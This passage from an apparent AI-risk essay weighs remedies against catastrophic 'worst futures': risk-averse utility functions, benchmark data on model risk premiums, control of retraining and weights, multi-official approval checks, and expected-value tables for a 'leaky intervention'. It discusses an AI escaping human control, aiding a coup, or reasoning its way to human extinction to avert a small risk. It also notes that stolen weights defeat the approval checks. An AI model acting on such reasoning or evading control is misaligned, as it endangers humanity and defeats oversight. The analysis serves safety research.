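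The proposal fails if the AI is nearly certain to win, or if caution learned from small bets doesn't extend to a bet on the whole world. Forethought reports that in early experiments this caution carried over to very high stakes substantially but imperfectly. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) found that frontier models already become more cautious as stakes rise. Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had a risk premium, the discount they would accept for certainty, of about 5% at the lowest stakes and 15% at $10 million. Those premiums are far too small, since an AI with α at 0.01 would trade an even chance of $10 million for a certain $70.

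This remedy could also cause the catastrophe it is meant to prevent. The utility function has an upper limit of 1 but no lower limit. If an AI applied it to human welfare instead of its own wealth, a loss of 1,000 units would score about −22,000, so a 1 in 22,000 chance of such a loss would outweigh any possible gain. Forethought warns that such an AI might try to drive humanity extinct to guard against a tiny risk of something worse. This is Pettigrew's argument for a quiet end, but the AI might act on it. Forethought therefore advises companies to pair this kind of caution with following instructions within fixed limits, not with the goal of maximizing welfare. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) includes a test on gambles with lives as well as money, which is a suitable way to look for this problem.

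### Who can give the orders

None of these designs stops people from misusing an AI that works as intended. One remedy is an alignment method that doesn't serve every operator equally, such as aligning the AI with everyone whose interests count morally. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung suggest research on such methods, on AIs with limited goals, and on AIs that follow learned habits instead of making long plans. An AI that can't plan would be of little use in a coup, but it would also be of little use for most valuable work.

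Whoever can retrain the AI can change whom it serves, so access to retraining matters as much as the original goal. Publishing the weights lets anyone retrain the model, while keeping them secret leaves that power with a few people, which is also dangerous. Companies have a commercial reason to put paying users ahead of everyone else, and Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung want them to document how they balance those interests.

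The earlier suggestion to have several parties approve any change to the AI's goals could extend to any order with large effects, but it works only if the parties are independent. Suppose three officials must agree and each has a 5% chance of joining a plot. If they decide independently, the chance that all three join is 1 in 8,000. But if there is also a 1% chance that a government coerces all three at once, the total is slightly above 1%, and adding a fourth official under the same government would hardly reduce it. The officials therefore have to answer to different authorities, ideally in different countries. Requiring their approval slows urgent corrections, and someone who steals a copy of the weights can bypass it.

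Even so, such checks, like the governance measures mentioned earlier, rarely reduce one risk by increasing the other. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung add that social conditions affect misuse more than they affect a sudden takeover, because no institution could restrain a sufficiently powerful AI once it had escaped human control.

### Working on the worst futures directly

Someone with a limited budget may have to choose between these remedies and general alignment research. The leaky intervention's figures allow a rough comparison. If a good future is worth 1, flawed survival 0.1, failure 0 and a worst future −h, then moving one percentage point of probability from failure to the other outcomes, in the leaky intervention's proportions, adds 0.00545 − 0.0005h to expected value. Moving d percentage points from worst futures to failure adds 0.01dh.

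If h is 1, direct work has to lower the chance of a worst future by half a point to match one point of general work. If h is 5, a reduction of only 0.06 points is enough. But there is much less risk for direct work to remove, because the leaky intervention has only a 2% chance of a worst future. Eliminating that chance entirely would add 0.02 at h = 1, compared with 0.099 from the intervention itself. At h = 5, eliminating it would add 0.10, which is more than the 0.059 from the intervention.

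General progress may also solve some of these problems without targeted work. The Center on Long-Term Risk expects that advanced AIs would probably adopt surrogate goals or similar arrangements by default, because these make every party better off. It still favors working on them now, since early AIs or their developers might make commitments that rule them out. Other direct work can be prioritized the same way. Research can wait if later AIs could do it just as well, but decisions about who controls the weights or which commitments an AI may make often have to be made earlier.

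Direct work can also backfire. Yudkowsky notes that identifying a bad outcome to an AI brings its design closer to one that produces that outcome. A dataset that teaches models in detail which fates are worse than death might help them avoid those fates, but it would undo much of the separation that a single label provides. Where possible, direct work should change what an AI can do or who can command it, without teaching it to rank terrible outcomes in finer detail.

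### Repairing the leaky intervention

Suppose the leaky intervention's developers turn their AI into a limited-task AI with one label for death and everything worse. Suppose also that the 1% chance of a worst future without any intervention splits, as in the earlier breakdown, into 0.9% for lasting dictatorships and 0.1% for hells, and that the leak is entirely hells caused by near misses, which raises the chance of a hell to 1.1%. The cumulative probabilities are in brackets, and the last column shows one way the repair might turn out.

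| Future | Doing nothing | Leaky intervention | Limited-task version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hell | 0.1% (0.1%) | 1.1% (1.1%) | 0.05% (0.05%) |
| Lasting dictatorship | 0.9% (1%) | 0.9% (2%) | 0.95% (1%) |
| Failure | 50% (51%) | 30% (32%) | 40% (41%) |
| Flawed survival | 29% (80%) | 38% (70%) | 36% (77%) |
| Good future | 20% (100%) | 30% (100%) | 23% (100%) |

To restore dominance, the repair has to cut the chance of a hell by 91%, from 1.1% to 0.1%, if dictatorships stay as likely as before. In the table, dictatorships become slightly more likely because the AI is more obedient, so the required cut rises to 95%. If the chance of a dictatorship rose by more than 0.1 percentage points, even eliminating hells wouldn't be enough, and the developers would also need a check on those who command the AI.

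The test allows far more leeway on usefulness. The limited-task version gives up half of the reduction in failure and seven of the ten points added to good futures, yet it still dominates doing nothing. Developers can therefore accept a much weaker AI to eliminate the risk of a hell. Showing that they have eliminated it is harder. In the simulated-worlds experiment, about 6,000 trained copies would have to run without a single hell before researchers could be 95% confident that the rate was below 0.05%. That confidence would apply only to faults that the simulation included.

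The repaired version also isn't necessarily better than the leaky one just because it dominates doing nothing. If a dictatorship is as bad as a good future is good, the leaky intervention still has the higher expected value for anyone who thinks a hell is less than about seven times as bad as a dictatorship. Those people would need some other reason to accept the repair, such as caution or the need to agree with people who fear hells more.
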